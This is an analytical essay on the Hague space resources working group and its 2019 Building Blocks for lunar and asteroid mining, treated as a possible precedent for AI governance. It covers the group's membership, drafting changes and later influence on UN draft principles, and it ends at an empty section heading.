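# The Hague Space Resources Working Group and Its Building Blocks as a Model for AI Governance

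## What was the Hague group, and how did it reach its decisions?

The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group (the Hague group) was a body of academics, company representatives, civil society organisations and government officials. It met from 2016 to 2019, hosted by the Institute of Air and Space Law at Leiden University in the Netherlands, to work out what international rules for mining the Moon and asteroids should cover. On 12 November 2019 its members adopted the Building Blocks, twenty short, non-binding provisions intended as groundwork for a later international agreement or code of conduct. The group is a candidate precedent for AI governance because its mixed membership wrote rules outside the United Nations, before anyone could mine anything in space and without waiting for a treaty.

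### The law the group inherited

Space law is based on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars states from claiming outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, a rule known as non-appropriation. Article VI makes each state answerable for what its companies do in space, as well as its own agencies, so governments must authorise private missions and keep supervising them. Article IX requires states to act with due regard for one another's interests, and to consult before doing anything they have reason to think could harmfully interfere with others' activities.

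The treaty does not settle who owns ice once somebody has dug it up. You can read the ban in Article II as covering the ice, since a company that keeps everything it extracts from a site has most of what owning the site would give it. You can also read the ban as covering only the ground, much as fishers own their catch without owning the sea. Osada (2023), in *Governance of Space Resources Activities*, works through the drafting history and concludes that what matters is preventing the bad consequences of mining, and that "legal or illegal" is the wrong question.

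States had already tried to settle the matter by treaty. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which decides by consensus, adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979. It declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Very few countries joined, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

So governments began to answer the question with national laws. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the space resources they recover. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the second country to do so, according to The Space Review. In the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Building blocks of a future space economy*, a set of interviews from November 2019, the agency's Mathias Link said that investors and entrepreneurs needed legal certainty, that a national law was one of the first things Luxembourg could do to provide it, and that everyone knew it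 could only be a first step.

The Hague group was certainly early in relation to the technology, and Link spoke of markets that did not yet exist, but it was not early in relation to the law. The American statute answering the ownership question was in force before the group first met, and Luxembourg's followed while the group was still drafting. One of these two governments would help to pay for the group's work.

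### From a roundtable to a working group

The Hague Institute for Global Justice brought industry leaders, scientists, diplomats and lawyers together for a roundtable on space resources on 1 December 2014. Its organiser, Giuseppe Reibaldi, had spent 35 years at the European Space Agency and later became the Hague group's executive secretary. In the Luxembourg interviews he dates the roundtable to December 2015, but the group's written records consistently give 2014, so he seems to have misremembered the year. Reibaldi credits the Dutch foreign ministry's support with turning the roundtable into a standing group.

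He did not want to simply leave the matter to COPUOS because, he said, UN discussions are cumbersome and industry could not wait decades. Link made the same point more gently, saying that at the UN "you have to make the whole world agree basically". He saw the group as preparing material that the UN could pick up later.

For most purposes, the group's founding year is 2016, but accounts differ, mostly because they count from different events. Leiden University's *Press Release of the Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group* (2017) gives the starting year as 2015, while the university's later pages give 2016. *The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group* (2018), a factsheet that the Dutch government circulated at COPUOS, dates the start of activities to October 2015 and the start of the first phase to January 2016. The members held a teleconference on a first draft text on 22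 January 2016 and met in person that April.

The group's work was planned to last two years. At their fourth meeting, in September 2017, the members agreed on nineteen provisions (the 2017 draft), and they and the host institutions decided to continue for another two years. *The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group* (Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and colleagues, 2017) states openly that the extension was meant to increase the group's legitimacy by bringing in more stakeholders. Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and their colleagues helped to run the group, and most of the detailed accounts of its procedure come from them or from their university. The accounts are therefore reliable on the rules but less reliable on how well the rules worked.

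### Who could decide and who could speak

A consortium of institutions created the group by signing a memorandum of understanding. Leiden was the founding partner. The others in the first phase were the Catholic University of Santos in Brazil, the University of Melbourne, Padjajaran University in Indonesia, the University of Cape Town and the Secure World Foundation, an American foundation that works on space sustainability. Melbourne dropped out for the second phase, and three partners joined: the University of Luxembourg, Japan's Nishimura Institute of Advanced Legal Studies and the American Ten to the Ninth Plus Foundation. The partners set strategy and promised to publicise the work in their own countries. Padjajaran, for instance, ran a workshop in Jakarta in August 2017 with the Indonesian space agency.

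A small secretariat at Leiden ran the group from day to day. It consisted of Reibaldi, chair René Lefeber, and vice-chairs Michael Simpson and Olavo Bittencourt Neto. The secretariat also had influence over the text, because it revised the draft after the first meeting in light of the discussion and circulated the new version for comment before the next one.

The group's members made its decisions. They came from governments, companies, universities, international organisations and NGOs. The group capped their number at 25 in the first phase and 35 in the second. It invited them to every teleconference and meeting, and asked for their views before and after each meeting.

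Observers had far less say than members. They were professionals working on space resources who applied to the secretariat. They could attend the face-to-face meetings if the venue had room, but not the teleconferences, and they spoke only when the chair invited them to, after the members had given their views. They could also send in comments, which the members were free to ignore. The group limited how many observers could come from one organisation, but not the total number. Leiden University's *The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group* also describes a wider group of people who received updates but could not attend any meetings.

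The apparent conflict between the group's reported headcounts disappears once you separate members from observers and date each figure. *The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group* (Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and colleagues, 2018) gives one pair of numbers for the second phase, and the group's closing press release, published by SpaceWatch.Global, gives the final pair.

| Date | Members | Observers | Source |
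|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 22 | 42 | Masson-Zwaan and colleagues |
| April 2018 | 28 | 45 | The Netherlands |
| Later in 2018 | 26 | over 50 | Masson-Zwaan and colleagues |
| November 2019 | 32 | more than 90 | SpaceWatch.Global |

Reibaldi's figure of about 120 people from 34 countries matches the bottom row if you add the two columns together. The *Joint contribution submitted by Luxembourg and the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2024) gives "around 30 members and observers", which can only be right for the members. The difference matters because observers took part but had no say in the result.

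During its second phase, the group added two advisory panels. The technical panel looked at safety zones (areas around an operation where a state may restrict others' access for a time) and radio frequencies for deep-space missions, and gave general engineering advice on the draft. The socio-economic panel covered topics including responsible investment, data-sharing and capacity building. *Civil Society Participation in Space Exploration Policy* (Christensen 2019) reports that this panel had expertise in anthropology and development as well as economics. Christensen worked for the Secure World Foundation, one of the group's sponsors. Both panels reported to the members, who kept the power to decide.

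### Consultation and consensus

The group published the 2017 draft and invited public comments until 1 July 2018, a deadline it later extended to 15 October. People could reply by email or through an online questionnaire. In April 2018 the group took booklets of the draft to the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee and held a side event there to ask delegates for feedback. The members went through the comments at a meeting in Luxembourg that November and returned to the text in Leiden in April 2019.

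A comparison of the 2017 draft with the final text gives a mixed picture of how much the consultation changed. As the deadline approached, Masson-Zwaan and colleagues reported "several comments", which does not suggest a large number. Some commenters wanted the provisions to include sustainability, and the final text adds the word "sustainable" to a principle on the use of resources. They also wanted a definition of the term and did not get one. A common request was to widen the definition of "space object" to cover things launched from space, but the final definition still covers only things launched from Earth. Others offered definitions of "harmful interference", an important phrase in the text, which the members left undefined. None of this is evidence of bad faith, since a drafting group may turn suggestions down. But commenters could only make suggestions, and the same thirty or so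 members decided which to adopt.

The members adopted the final text by consensus, according to a notice in an air and space law journal, *Adoption of the Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework*. COPUOS also decides by consensus, but the Hague group's informality made consensus much easier to reach. At COPUOS any member state can block a text, and a government that agrees to one will be reminded of it later. In the Hague group, a country that sent nobody could not block anything, and those present were agreeing to a list of topics and suggested wording that committed no government. Link liked the informality because people talked openly.

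Even so, agreement took years on some points, including priority rights, which are registered, temporary rights to work a site ahead of others, and benefit sharing, which was probably harder to settle. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires that the use of space be for the benefit of all countries, but leaves open whether a mining company owes anyone money. Mahulena Hofmann, a law professor at the University of Luxembourg, recalled in the Luxembourg interviews that the sharpest tension was between participants from different kinds of economy, not between companies and states. Those from what she called quasi-planned economies wanted to oblige operators to pay part of their gains into an international fund, while those from liberal economies wanted contributions to be voluntary. The final text mentions a fund as one possible form of benefit but rules out compulsory payments, which fairly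 clearly favors the liberal economies' position. Hofmann calls the settlement a huge achievement of long discussion and trust-building.

### Was it "non-state-led"?

Some writers classify the Hague group as a private initiative. Osada discusses the Building Blocks under the heading "Inputs from Non-State Actors", and conference slides on the website of UNOOSA, the UN's space office, describe the group as "non-governmental". This is fair in one sense, because national delegations did not negotiate the text and a mixed membership decided to adopt it.

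But the group probably would not have existed without the Dutch state. Its chair, Lefeber, was an official of the Dutch foreign ministry, and the Dutch site Centrum Internationaal Recht even says that the group worked under the chairmanship of the Netherlands. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and economic affairs helped fund both phases. The Luxembourg government also contributed, according to the Luxembourg Space Agency, and the group held two of its last three meetings in Luxembourg. The Dutch delegation reported on the group to COPUOS year after year, and in 2024 the Dutch and Luxembourg governments jointly submitted the Building Blocks to a UN working group.

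Christensen's own label, a "Track 1.5 process", is better than "non-state-led", which is misleading about who started the process and who took its result to the UN. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks among private experts Track 2. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outsiders. "Government-backed and multistakeholder" would also work.

### Who was in the room

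The obvious objection to such a group is that it picks its own participants. Nobody elected the members, the cap kept their number small, and a body seeking "major stakeholders" tends to select those who already have a stake, which in space mining means companies and rich countries.

Considerable evidence supports this worry. *The Industry Perspective*, a set of slides by Acierno, the chairman of the technical panel, lists seven companies. Three were American (Deep Space Industries, Planetary Resources and Maxar Technologies), and the other four came from Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada. None came from Africa, Latin America, China or India. Two of the seven, Deep Space Industries and Japan's ispace, also helped fund the group. The Luxembourg government, another funder, had put money into Planetary Resources. Reibaldi openly argued that companies do the actual work and that investment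 will not come unless they feel comfortable with the law, so the group involved industry from the start.

There is no sign that a sponsor used its funding to secure a clause. Hofmann found that the operators were keen to work under rules and did not resist obligations. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is also what one would expect if the companies and states taking part wanted roughly the same thing.

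The group's defenders can point to the open call for members in January 2018, the partners in Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, the public consultation, and the 34 countries involved. They can also argue that the dispute over compulsory payments could not have happened if everyone in the group had come from liberal economies. These are good answers, and many expert groups could not give as many.

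They do not fully meet the objection, though. The open call went out four months after the 22 members of the first phase had agreed on the 2017 draft, so newcomers joined a discussion that already had an agreed text. The sentence ruling out compulsory payments is identical in that draft and the final version. *Regulating Space Resource Activities* (2023) argues that free access to space gives states only formal equality, because only those with the means can benefit from it. An open call has the same limitation, because a seat in Leiden is worth most to people who already have the expertise and the travel budget.

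The consortium had no partner from China, Russia or India, and a partner university did not represent its government. Osada reports that when the states at COPUOS discussed their own working group in 2021, the calls for equitable access to space resources came from the G77 bloc of developing countries with China, and from Indonesia, whose Padjajaran University had been a partner in the Hague group from its first phase.

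## What do the Building Blocks say, and what did they leave open?

The Building Blocks list what future international rules for space mining should contain. Most of the twenty provisions begin "the international framework should", but the group deliberately left open what kind of document that framework would be. Davis (2017), in *The Hague Working Group on Space Resources*, described the group as agnostic about the form and thought a UN resolution or a model law for countries to copy was more likely than a treaty.

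A typical provision of the Building Blocks is that the framework *should* provide that states *shall* do something. The "should" is advice to whoever writes the framework, and the "shall" is the duty states would have if the writers took that advice and the framework were binding. Some of the advice is weaker, and is only for the framework to "enable", "permit" or "encourage" something.

### Adaptive governance

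Luxembourg and the Netherlands recalled in 2024 that the members had considered it "neither necessary nor feasible" to deal with space mining comprehensively. The members wanted rules to come step by step, each at the appropriate time and based on the technology and practice of the day. They called this adaptive governance and put it first among the framework's design principles, in block 4.2. Block 20 recommends developing mechanisms to review the framework and build on it.

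Leaving such details open is attractive because nobody can sensibly fix the width of a safety zone around a machine that hasn't been built. The members narrowed their subject for a similar reason. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues report that in 2018 the members were concentrating on resources used in space because they did not expect anyone to use space resources on Earth in the short to medium term. Their definitions also leave out the marketing and distribution of what a company extracts.

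States had put off detailed rules before. In the Moon Agreement, they promised to set up an international regime for lunar resources once exploitation was "about to become feasible". The Hague group went further by supplying some of the content in advance. But both texts depend on somebody deciding that the time has come, and on this point the final Building Blocks are vaguer than the draft. *Draft Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework* (2017) would have made an international body responsible for the framework's "modification or amendment". The members deleted those words. Under the final text, the body would still monitor and review how states apply the framework, but nobody is explicitly responsible for changing it.

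Some lawyers disagree with the whole approach. Radi, in *Space Mining in Practice* (2024), argues that states should regulate before disputes arise, because mining crews will be far from help when the first ones break out. The group's position seems stronger for numbers than for procedures. States lose little by waiting to set the width of a zone, but they will find it much harder to agree on who sets it once rivals have landed next to each other.

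### A company goes looking for ice

Suppose a private company wants to extract water ice near the Moon's south pole to supply astronauts with water and spacecraft with hydrogen and oxygen.

Space resource activities need a government's authorisation and supervision, because block 5 carries over both duties from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The authorisation must come from "the appropriate State", but the Building Blocks do not explain which state that is if a company has its headquarters in one country and launches from another. They also do not list the conditions a licence should contain.

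The company will not want a competitor to dig up ice it spent years locating, so it asks for a priority right under block 7. Its government enters the right in an international registry, and other countries recognise it. The right covers searching for the ice, recovering it, or both, up to a maximum area and for a maximum time. The group's Commentary, edited by Bittencourt Neto, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), explains each block and gives its legal basis and alternatives. According to Radi, it says priority rights are meant to protect a company's chance of earning back what it spent on finding and developing the site, and to keep competing companies from interfering with each other.

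Block 7 sets no figures for the area or duration of priority rights, which should depend on the circumstances of each project and so might vary widely. Sundahl (2019), in *An International Registry and Registrar for Priority Rights to Extract Resources*, suggests that areas of lunar ice may tend to be small if many operators want them, while a right to mine an asteroid that seldom comes near Earth might last a hundred years.

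The Building Blocks also leave unclear what the right would let its holder do. Some commenters on the 2017 draft asked the group to explain how a priority right differs from an exclusive one, but the final text has no explanation. Nor did the members say how to choose between rivals. Radi imagines two companies preparing missions to the same patch of the Moon, where the first to announce its mission is the second to land. Under block 7, only registration creates a right, so neither the announcement nor the landing would. Radi reads the block as broadly "first come, first served", but the members did not write that the first to register wins.

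Much would therefore depend on who runs the registry. Under Block 18, states would designate or set up one or more international bodies to run it, so an existing UN agency could take the role. The members did not settle whether the registry's staff could reject an application or would have to record whatever governments sent them.

Sundahl suggests one way to fill the gap, borrowed from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that keeps the register of radio frequencies. Our company would check an online map to see who else was working near its site. It would go elsewhere if interference looked certain, and if interference was only possible, it would talk to the neighbour and perhaps change its plans. Once it filed, existing operators nearby would get a notice and could object, which would start consultations. If those failed, the company could withdraw or go ahead and risk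 liability for damage.

Sundahl thinks that such a registry could work without priority rights. Once everyone knows where a company is working, the Outer Space Treaty's existing duties of due regard and consultation should protect it. Even a voluntary registry run by a nonprofit might be enough at first. This would spare states a hard negotiation, but Sundahl acknowledges that new law would be needed to limit how long and over how large an area a company may operate, and latecomers need those limits more than anything else.

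Under Block 8, the framework should let the company acquire resource rights over the ice it extracts, either through a national law or through an agreement between states, and should enable countries to recognise one another's grants. The same block requires that the use of resources respect non-appropriation. The company would own the ice it extracted but not the ice still in the ground. Whether Article II of the Outer Space Treaty allows even this has long been disputed, and the members assumed that it does. As Radi points out, telling operators to mine in accordance with the non-appropriation rule implies that they can.

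Before the company goes ahead, its government must require a review to establish that the operation will be safe (block 11). The Building Blocks do not say who should carry out the review. Most of the technical standards it would rely on do not exist, so the framework should encourage people to develop them.

The government may then set up a safety zone around the site. It can restrict access for a limited period if it gives timely public notice with its reasons. Leiden University records that the group's technical panel presented case studies on designating safety zones in November 2018, but the final text has no maximum size and no method for calculating one. The government that licensed the company decides what is "necessary" for safety and to avoid interference. If two zones might overlap, states should consult.

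If the digging throws up dust that could damage a neighbour's machines, block 12 requires the company's government to ensure that somebody monitors for harm, respond to any that occurs or is reasonably expected, and consider whether the company should change or stop its operation. The government doesn't have to order either. No outside body can order a halt, and the same government that approved the project decides how bad the dust is.

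Block 13 does not require the company to share any money it makes. The company's government must promote participation in space mining by all countries, especially developing ones, through means such as training, joint ventures, shared technology or an international fund. The company should also be encouraged to share benefits. Block 13 sets no minimum, so a government could probably pay for some scholarships and claim to have complied.

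Throughout the mission, the government would send information to a public database, separate from the registry of priority rights. Blocks 14 and 18 cover advance notice of the mission and its safety zone, the location and results of the work, and any harmful impacts. When the company leaves, its government must describe the condition of the site and any equipment still on it, though the text does not explicitly require the equipment to be removed. Governments may also take account of operators' "legitimate interests", which a company that has found good ice will think include keeping its location secret.

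Finally, the neighbour with the dusty machines may want compensation. Block 16 applies the existing space treaties on liability, and under block 19 the framework should encourage the parties to use courts, arbitration, consultation or some mixture. Block 19 also mentions the arbitration rules for space disputes that the Permanent Court of Arbitration issued in 2011. Those rules are optional, and nothing in the Building Blocks would force the company to arbitrate.

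### What two more years of discussion changed

The group went from nineteen blocks to twenty by splitting one in two, without adding a topic. The substantive changes are in the wording.

| Matter | 2017 draft | Final text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the framework covers | States and intergovernmental organisations | It could also regulate private conduct |
| What states answer for | Activities they authorised | All national activities, public or private |
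| Searching for resources | "Unrestricted search", alongside priority rights | Priority rights only |
| Source of resource rights | Unspecified | National laws or agreements between states |
| Interference with others | A flat prohibition | Consultation when interference seems possible |
| Preventing harm | A "precautionary approach" | "Appropriate measures" |
| When states must respond to harm | When it occurs | Also when they can reasonably expect it |
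| Overlapping safety zones | No provision | Consultation |

Replacing the "precautionary approach" with "appropriate measures" looks like the largest concession to operators, though it is smaller than the change of phrase suggests. Governments that take a precautionary approach act against a serious risk before they have proof of it, whereas "appropriate measures" could mean almost anything. But the members also extended the duty to respond to cover harm that has not happened yet, which restores part of what they removed. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues' preliminary summary of the public comments includes no request to drop precaution, so the consultation does not obviously explain the change.

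The change on interference gets less attention but may matter just as much. Under the draft, mining operations "shall not harmfully interfere" with other space activities. The final version replaces this with a duty to consult, following Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. Avoiding interference is still one of the aims of the "appropriate measures", so a miner's government would have to try to prevent it.

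The draft contained two sentences about the search for resources that were hard to reconcile. One allowed everyone to search without restriction, and the other allowed an operator to obtain a priority right to search a particular area. The members kept only the second. Other prospectors can still appeal to the freedom of exploration in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, since the framework should be consistent with international law, but they can no longer cite the Building Blocks for a right to search without restriction.

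The wider scope partly offsets this. The draft framework addressed only governments and intergovernmental bodies, while the final text also allows for rules on what companies themselves do, which would suit a code of conduct, for example. Such rules are optional, however, because the text uses the word "could", and block 5 still makes states answer for their companies.

A smaller edit affects the lunar south pole in particular. The draft excluded solar energy from the definition of a space resource, but the final version includes it when collected from "unique and scarce locations". A few ridges near the lunar poles seem to fit that description because they get sunlight most of the year, so a company might seek a priority right over the sunlight as well as the ice.

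The other edit narrowed the protection for crossing a safety zone. The draft protected free access for anyone conducting space activities. The final text protects it for "another operator", and the definitions limit operators to those who search for or extract resources. Taken literally, this wording protects access for a rival miner but not for a crew on its way to repair a telescope. The crew would have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty, which guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

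### First movers, fairness and appropriation

The Building Blocks can easily be read as rules written for whoever gets to the Moon first. They offer operators legal certainty, priority at the best sites and ownership of what they extract, and they call for the framework to take "particular account" of pioneers, while everyone else gets promises of cooperation.

This is somewhat unfair to the group. The same list of principles also takes particular account of developing countries and science, and regard for pioneers has a precedent in the Moon Agreement. That agreement, the most redistributive of the space treaties, gives special consideration to countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. Australia, Austria and the Netherlands' *Relevant considerations for developing a set of initial recommended principles* (2023) sets four texts side by side. Under benefit-sharing, the entries for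 the Outer Space Treaty and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles from 2020, are blank. The entry for the Moon Agreement is "equitable sharing" of the benefits among its parties, and the entry for the Building Blocks is block 13. On this subject, the Building Blocks go further than the Outer Space Treaty, which nearly every country accepts, but not as far as the Moon Agreement, which few have joined.

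Still, the group could have left more open. In *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, Su (2022) supports priority rights and thinks the ban on appropriation does not cover mining. Yet he argues that states should not discard either compulsory-style ideas such as monetary benefit-sharing or a "parallel system", even though the major space powers would resist. In a parallel system, an idea from the law of the deep seabed, miners set aside part of what they have explored for an international enterprise or for developing countries. Ruling out compulsory payments in advance conflicted with the Hague group's task of preparing a negotiation without deciding its result.

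The limits on priority rights also protect latecomers less than they seem to. The Building Blocks propose limits on a right's duration and area, but none on how much the holder may extract or how many sites one company or country may hold. An expired fishing right leaves something for the next holder because fish breed, but ice in a lunar crater does not come back on any useful timescale. The expiry date therefore doesn't help the next company if the first can empty the site before its right runs out.

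The charge of appropriation is more serious because, if correct, it would make parts of the scheme illegal. Article II prohibits national appropriation by claims of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A state that reserves a site for its company and then surrounds it with a safety zone could be appropriating the site, even if it never claims it as territory. Mallowan, Rapp and Topka note that critics may see protective zones in space as a way of building "spheres of influence". *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities*, a preprint by Gilbert, reports that Boley and Byers call the Artemis Accords' safety zones akin to national appropriation, though others dispute this.

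The group built in protections against this. A priority right expires, and gives no ownership of the ground or of anything still in it. A safety zone has to be necessary, and restricting access to it requires public reasons and a time limit. Radi accepts that a reasonably temporary zone is not a claim of sovereignty, but he is less sure that states may restrict the freedom to explore and use space in this way. The text does not resolve this, since a zone must not impede free access but a government may restrict access to it. Presumably the members meant that others can normally pass through and must stay out during dangerous operations, but they did not write that down.

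Erdem Burger, writing for SpaceWatch.Global, defends safety zones by analogy with the law of the sea. States may declare them around offshore installations without acquiring any territory, so a zone on the Moon need not amount to appropriation either. The analogy holds in principle, but zones at sea may extend no more than 500 metres from the installation's outer edge, and this cap does a lot to stop a safety measure from becoming a land grab. The Building Blocks set no such cap, and they do not prohibit renewing a "limited period" as soon as it ends.

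## Did states use the Building Blocks afterwards?

States have used the Building Blocks mainly as a source for talks at the UN. The first UN draft of principles on space mining, from March 2025, has definitions and a safety-zone clause that closely follow the Hague group's wording. But the draft principles omit priority rights, the group's most original proposal. By then, the United States and its partners had also written their own rules.

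### The American route and the UN route

The first major move after November 2019 came in April 2020, when US President Trump signed Executive Order 13914, on encouraging international support for the recovery and use of space resources. The order rejected the idea of outer space as a global commons and told the Secretary of State to seek arrangements with other countries (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities on the Moon*, 2026).

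The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civil space exploration, followed in October 2020. The eight original signatories included Luxembourg and Japan, while the Netherlands did not sign until 2023. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also agree to notify others and coordinate with them inside "safety zones", which should end when the operation does.

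Japan passed a space resources law in 2021, under which a company owns what it extracts if it follows a government-approved plan. Block 8 provides for states to grant resource rights in this way, but Japan could have taken the idea from the American and Luxembourg laws, which already did the same. *Can National Laws on Space Resources Serve as Evidence of Customary International Law?* (Ünüvar 2022) describes a three-step cycle in which international law supplies vague principles, national laws make them specific, and governments then seek international acceptance of their interpretation. The Accords fit the third step well, as does much of the Hague group's work.

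The international lawyer Rossana Deplano argues that the Accords replaced anticipatory rules, written before anyone needs them, with adaptive governance. This seems a fair description, but the Hague group had made adaptive governance its first design principle eleven months earlier. The two texts differ in who adapts the rules. Under the Accords, the signatories work out the details through their own missions, whereas the Building Blocks expect an international framework and an international body to monitor it.

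The UN talks also originated before the Building Blocks. The COPUOS Legal Subcommittee first put space resources on its agenda in 2017, at Belgium's suggestion. In April 2019, seven months before the Hague group adopted the Building Blocks, Belgium and Greece proposed a dedicated working group. According to Riordan and colleagues, some delegations objected that existing law was sufficient and that such a group could hinder innovation.

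States agreed to set up the UN working group in 2021 but differed on its purpose. Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2021) records widespread support but "differing levels of enthusiasm". The United States saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive regime, though it would accept a working group with a pragmatic plan. The mandate published by UNOOSA is accordingly modest. The UN working group studies existing law, assesses whether more is needed and develops "initial recommended principles", which COPUOS must approve by consensus and the General Assembly may then adopt.

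### How the text reached the UN

Luxembourg and the Netherlands say that COPUOS members have had access to the Hague group's Commentary since early 2020. The two governments also submitted the Building Blocks to the Legal Subcommittee as a formal working paper, which Riordan and colleagues cite. In 2023 Australia, Austria and the Netherlands circulated a conference room paper with their side-by-side comparison of the Building Blocks, two treaties and the Artemis Accords.

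The Netherlands and Luxembourg made a joint submission to the UN working group on 12 November 2024, exactly five years after the Hague group adopted the Building Blocks. They reprinted the blocks and recommended each as addressing an issue that states should consider for a future regime. By then the text had been translated into French, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Italian.

The Building Blocks had a stronger claim to the UN working group's attention because governments submitted them than they would have had if their academic and corporate drafters had done so. Under its terms of reference, the group "shall consider" what member states send in. It takes account of papers from observers and other outsiders "as appropriate", if the chair and vice-chair, after consulting the members, regard them as relevant.

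The Building Blocks also had many competitors. UNOOSA lists eighteen contributions from states on the draft principles, including ones from China, Russia, Indonesia and Mexico. Luxembourg sent its own paper as well as the joint one.

### The UN drafts

Steven Freeland, a law professor who was then vice-chair of the UN working group, wrote the first draft, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). Part 1 has ten principles on which states seemed to share a general understanding, and many of them restate the Outer Space Treaty. Part 2 collects provisions that some delegations wanted but on which there was no such understanding.

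The UN draft is clearer than the Building Blocks about who can change the framework, because its Principle 10 allows states to review and revise the principles through COPUOS as mining develops. The Building Blocks don't explicitly give anyone that responsibility.

Revised versions followed in July, October and December 2025. The July text, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), left much unsettled. It has square brackets around wording that states had not agreed on, including the choice between "shall" and "should" in the sentence that introduces the principles.

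At the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2026, the UN working group held four formal and four informal meetings and went through the draft in order. The United Nations' *Outer Space*, a machine transcript of the session, records the plan reported by Freeland, who by then chaired the group. He and the vice-chair would prepare a consolidated draft by early September, and states would hold up to six more meetings to try to reach consensus by 2027.

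The consolidated draft came out in September 2026, alongside the first of those meetings on the 24th. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, reports that the draft selects, combines or removes the alternatives in earlier versions, and that states may still revise it. The 2025 wording is therefore good evidence of the drafters' starting point, but weaker evidence of what states will accept.

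### Three provisions compared

The March 2025 draft is the most useful for tracing influence because it came before states had negotiated over the wording. The last column of the table matters as much as the others because a provision that repeats the Outer Space Treaty is weak evidence of the Hague group's influence.

| Provision | Building Blocks, 2019 | Artemis Accords, 2020 | UN draft, March 2025 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
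|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rights and a registry | Temporary right over a limited area, on registration | None | None among the principles | None, only due regard and consultation |
| Safety zones | Allowed, with public notice and temporary limits on access | Areas for notice and coordination | Allowed, but only in Part 2 | None, only due regard, consultation and free access |
| Benefit-sharing | Required, without compulsory payments | No provision | Sharing rules listed as possible later work | Use must benefit all countries, with nothing on payment |

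Priority rights are the best test of whether the UN drafters used the Building Blocks, because they could not have taken them from the treaty. The UN draft does not include priority rights. The closest thing is an international mechanism for licensing and coordinating mining and for registering the man-made objects used in it, which Part 2 lists as a topic for possible future work, but registering equipment would not reserve ice for anyone.

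The UN clause on safety zones closely resembles the one in the Building Blocks. The Building Blocks allow "a safety zone, or other area-based safety measure" around an area identified for mining, where necessary to assure safety and avoid harmful interference. The UN clause has the same structure and repeats the phrase about area-based measures, which appears in neither the treaty nor the Accords. The similar statement of purpose is weaker evidence of borrowing, because Article XII of the treaty already refers to assuring safety and avoiding interference when one country visits another's base on the Moon.

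Some of the UN clause's wording is also closer to the Accords than to the Building Blocks. It calls the zone "temporary" and includes "coordination" in brackets as a possible addition to "safety". The clause is in Part 2, so the closest match with the Building Blocks is in a provision that states had not agreed to include.

The UN draft does not adopt the Hague group's decision to rule out compulsory payments. It leaves open whether states should later write rules for sharing benefits equitably, and a member's proposal in the July text would have them explore ways of doing so under UN auspices. Open Lunar's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) lists benefit-sharing mechanisms among the matters under discussion that May. Even if the final principles require no payments, that will not show that states accepted block 13, since non-binding recommendations could hardly compel anyone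 to pay.

### Where the shared wording came from

The definition of a space resource looks like the Hague group's clearest success. The Building Blocks and the UN draft both cover "extractable and/or recoverable" resources that are abiotic (non-living) and "in situ", though the UN draft puts "in situ" in brackets. Both exclude satellite orbits, the radio spectrum and solar energy, in that order. Their definitions of mining activities are also similar, starting with the search for resources and going on to processing and transport.

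But the group had borrowed part of its definition. The 2015 American law defines a space resource as "an abiotic resource in situ in outer space", and the Building Blocks use the same words. The group added the part about extraction and recovery, and the exclusions. So the core of the UN definition probably passed from an American statute through a Dutch-hosted expert group to a UN draft, which is a small example of Ünüvar's cycle. The UN draft omits one of the group's refinements, the exception that counts sunlight as a resource in unique and scarce locations.

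The Hague group had assumed that extraction is lawful, but the wording that states were working with in the March draft came from the Accords. Part 2 states, in almost the same words as the Accords, that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The preamble's phrase about "critical support" for safe and sustainable activity in space also resembles the Accords. In October 2025, the sentence on extraction was still among the proposals without a "common understanding", according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

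Some of the UN draft comes from neither text. The draft would have states restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable, whereas the Building Blocks recommend only describing what the site looks like afterwards. It would also have states give priority to scientific missions, which is stronger than the Hague group's advice to take account of "the needs of science".

### Citations and shared people

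A citation is weaker evidence than shared wording because citing a document takes almost no effort. The July 2025 UN negotiating text includes an alternative introduction, proposed by one member, that cites the Building Blocks and then the Accords as efforts to clarify the law. States had not yet discussed this proposal in detail.

The Moon Village Association, an NGO with observer status at COPUOS, revised its own principles in February 2020 to make them consistent with the Building Blocks. The Moon Village Association (2023) later told COPUOS that its expert group on lunar activities built on the Hague text. This is weaker evidence of outside influence because the association's founder, Giuseppe Reibaldi, was also the Hague group's executive secretary.

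The Dutch government supplied the group's chair and then promoted its text in Vienna, where COPUOS meets. The Secure World Foundation, a partner in the group's consortium, made its own submission to the UN working group. These people and organisations gave the group influence at the UN, but they also make the document's own influence harder to isolate, since they would presumably have taken similar ideas there without it.

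Most of the large events would probably have happened without the Building Blocks. The United States had been committed to private mining since 2015 and could have issued its order and recruited partners without the Hague group. Japan had two existing national laws to follow. Belgium was already pushing for UN talks. The most likely difference is that Freeland would have had no ready-made definition or safety-zone clause to work from, and the first draft might have been vaguer or closer to the Accords.

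### What Russia, China and others wanted

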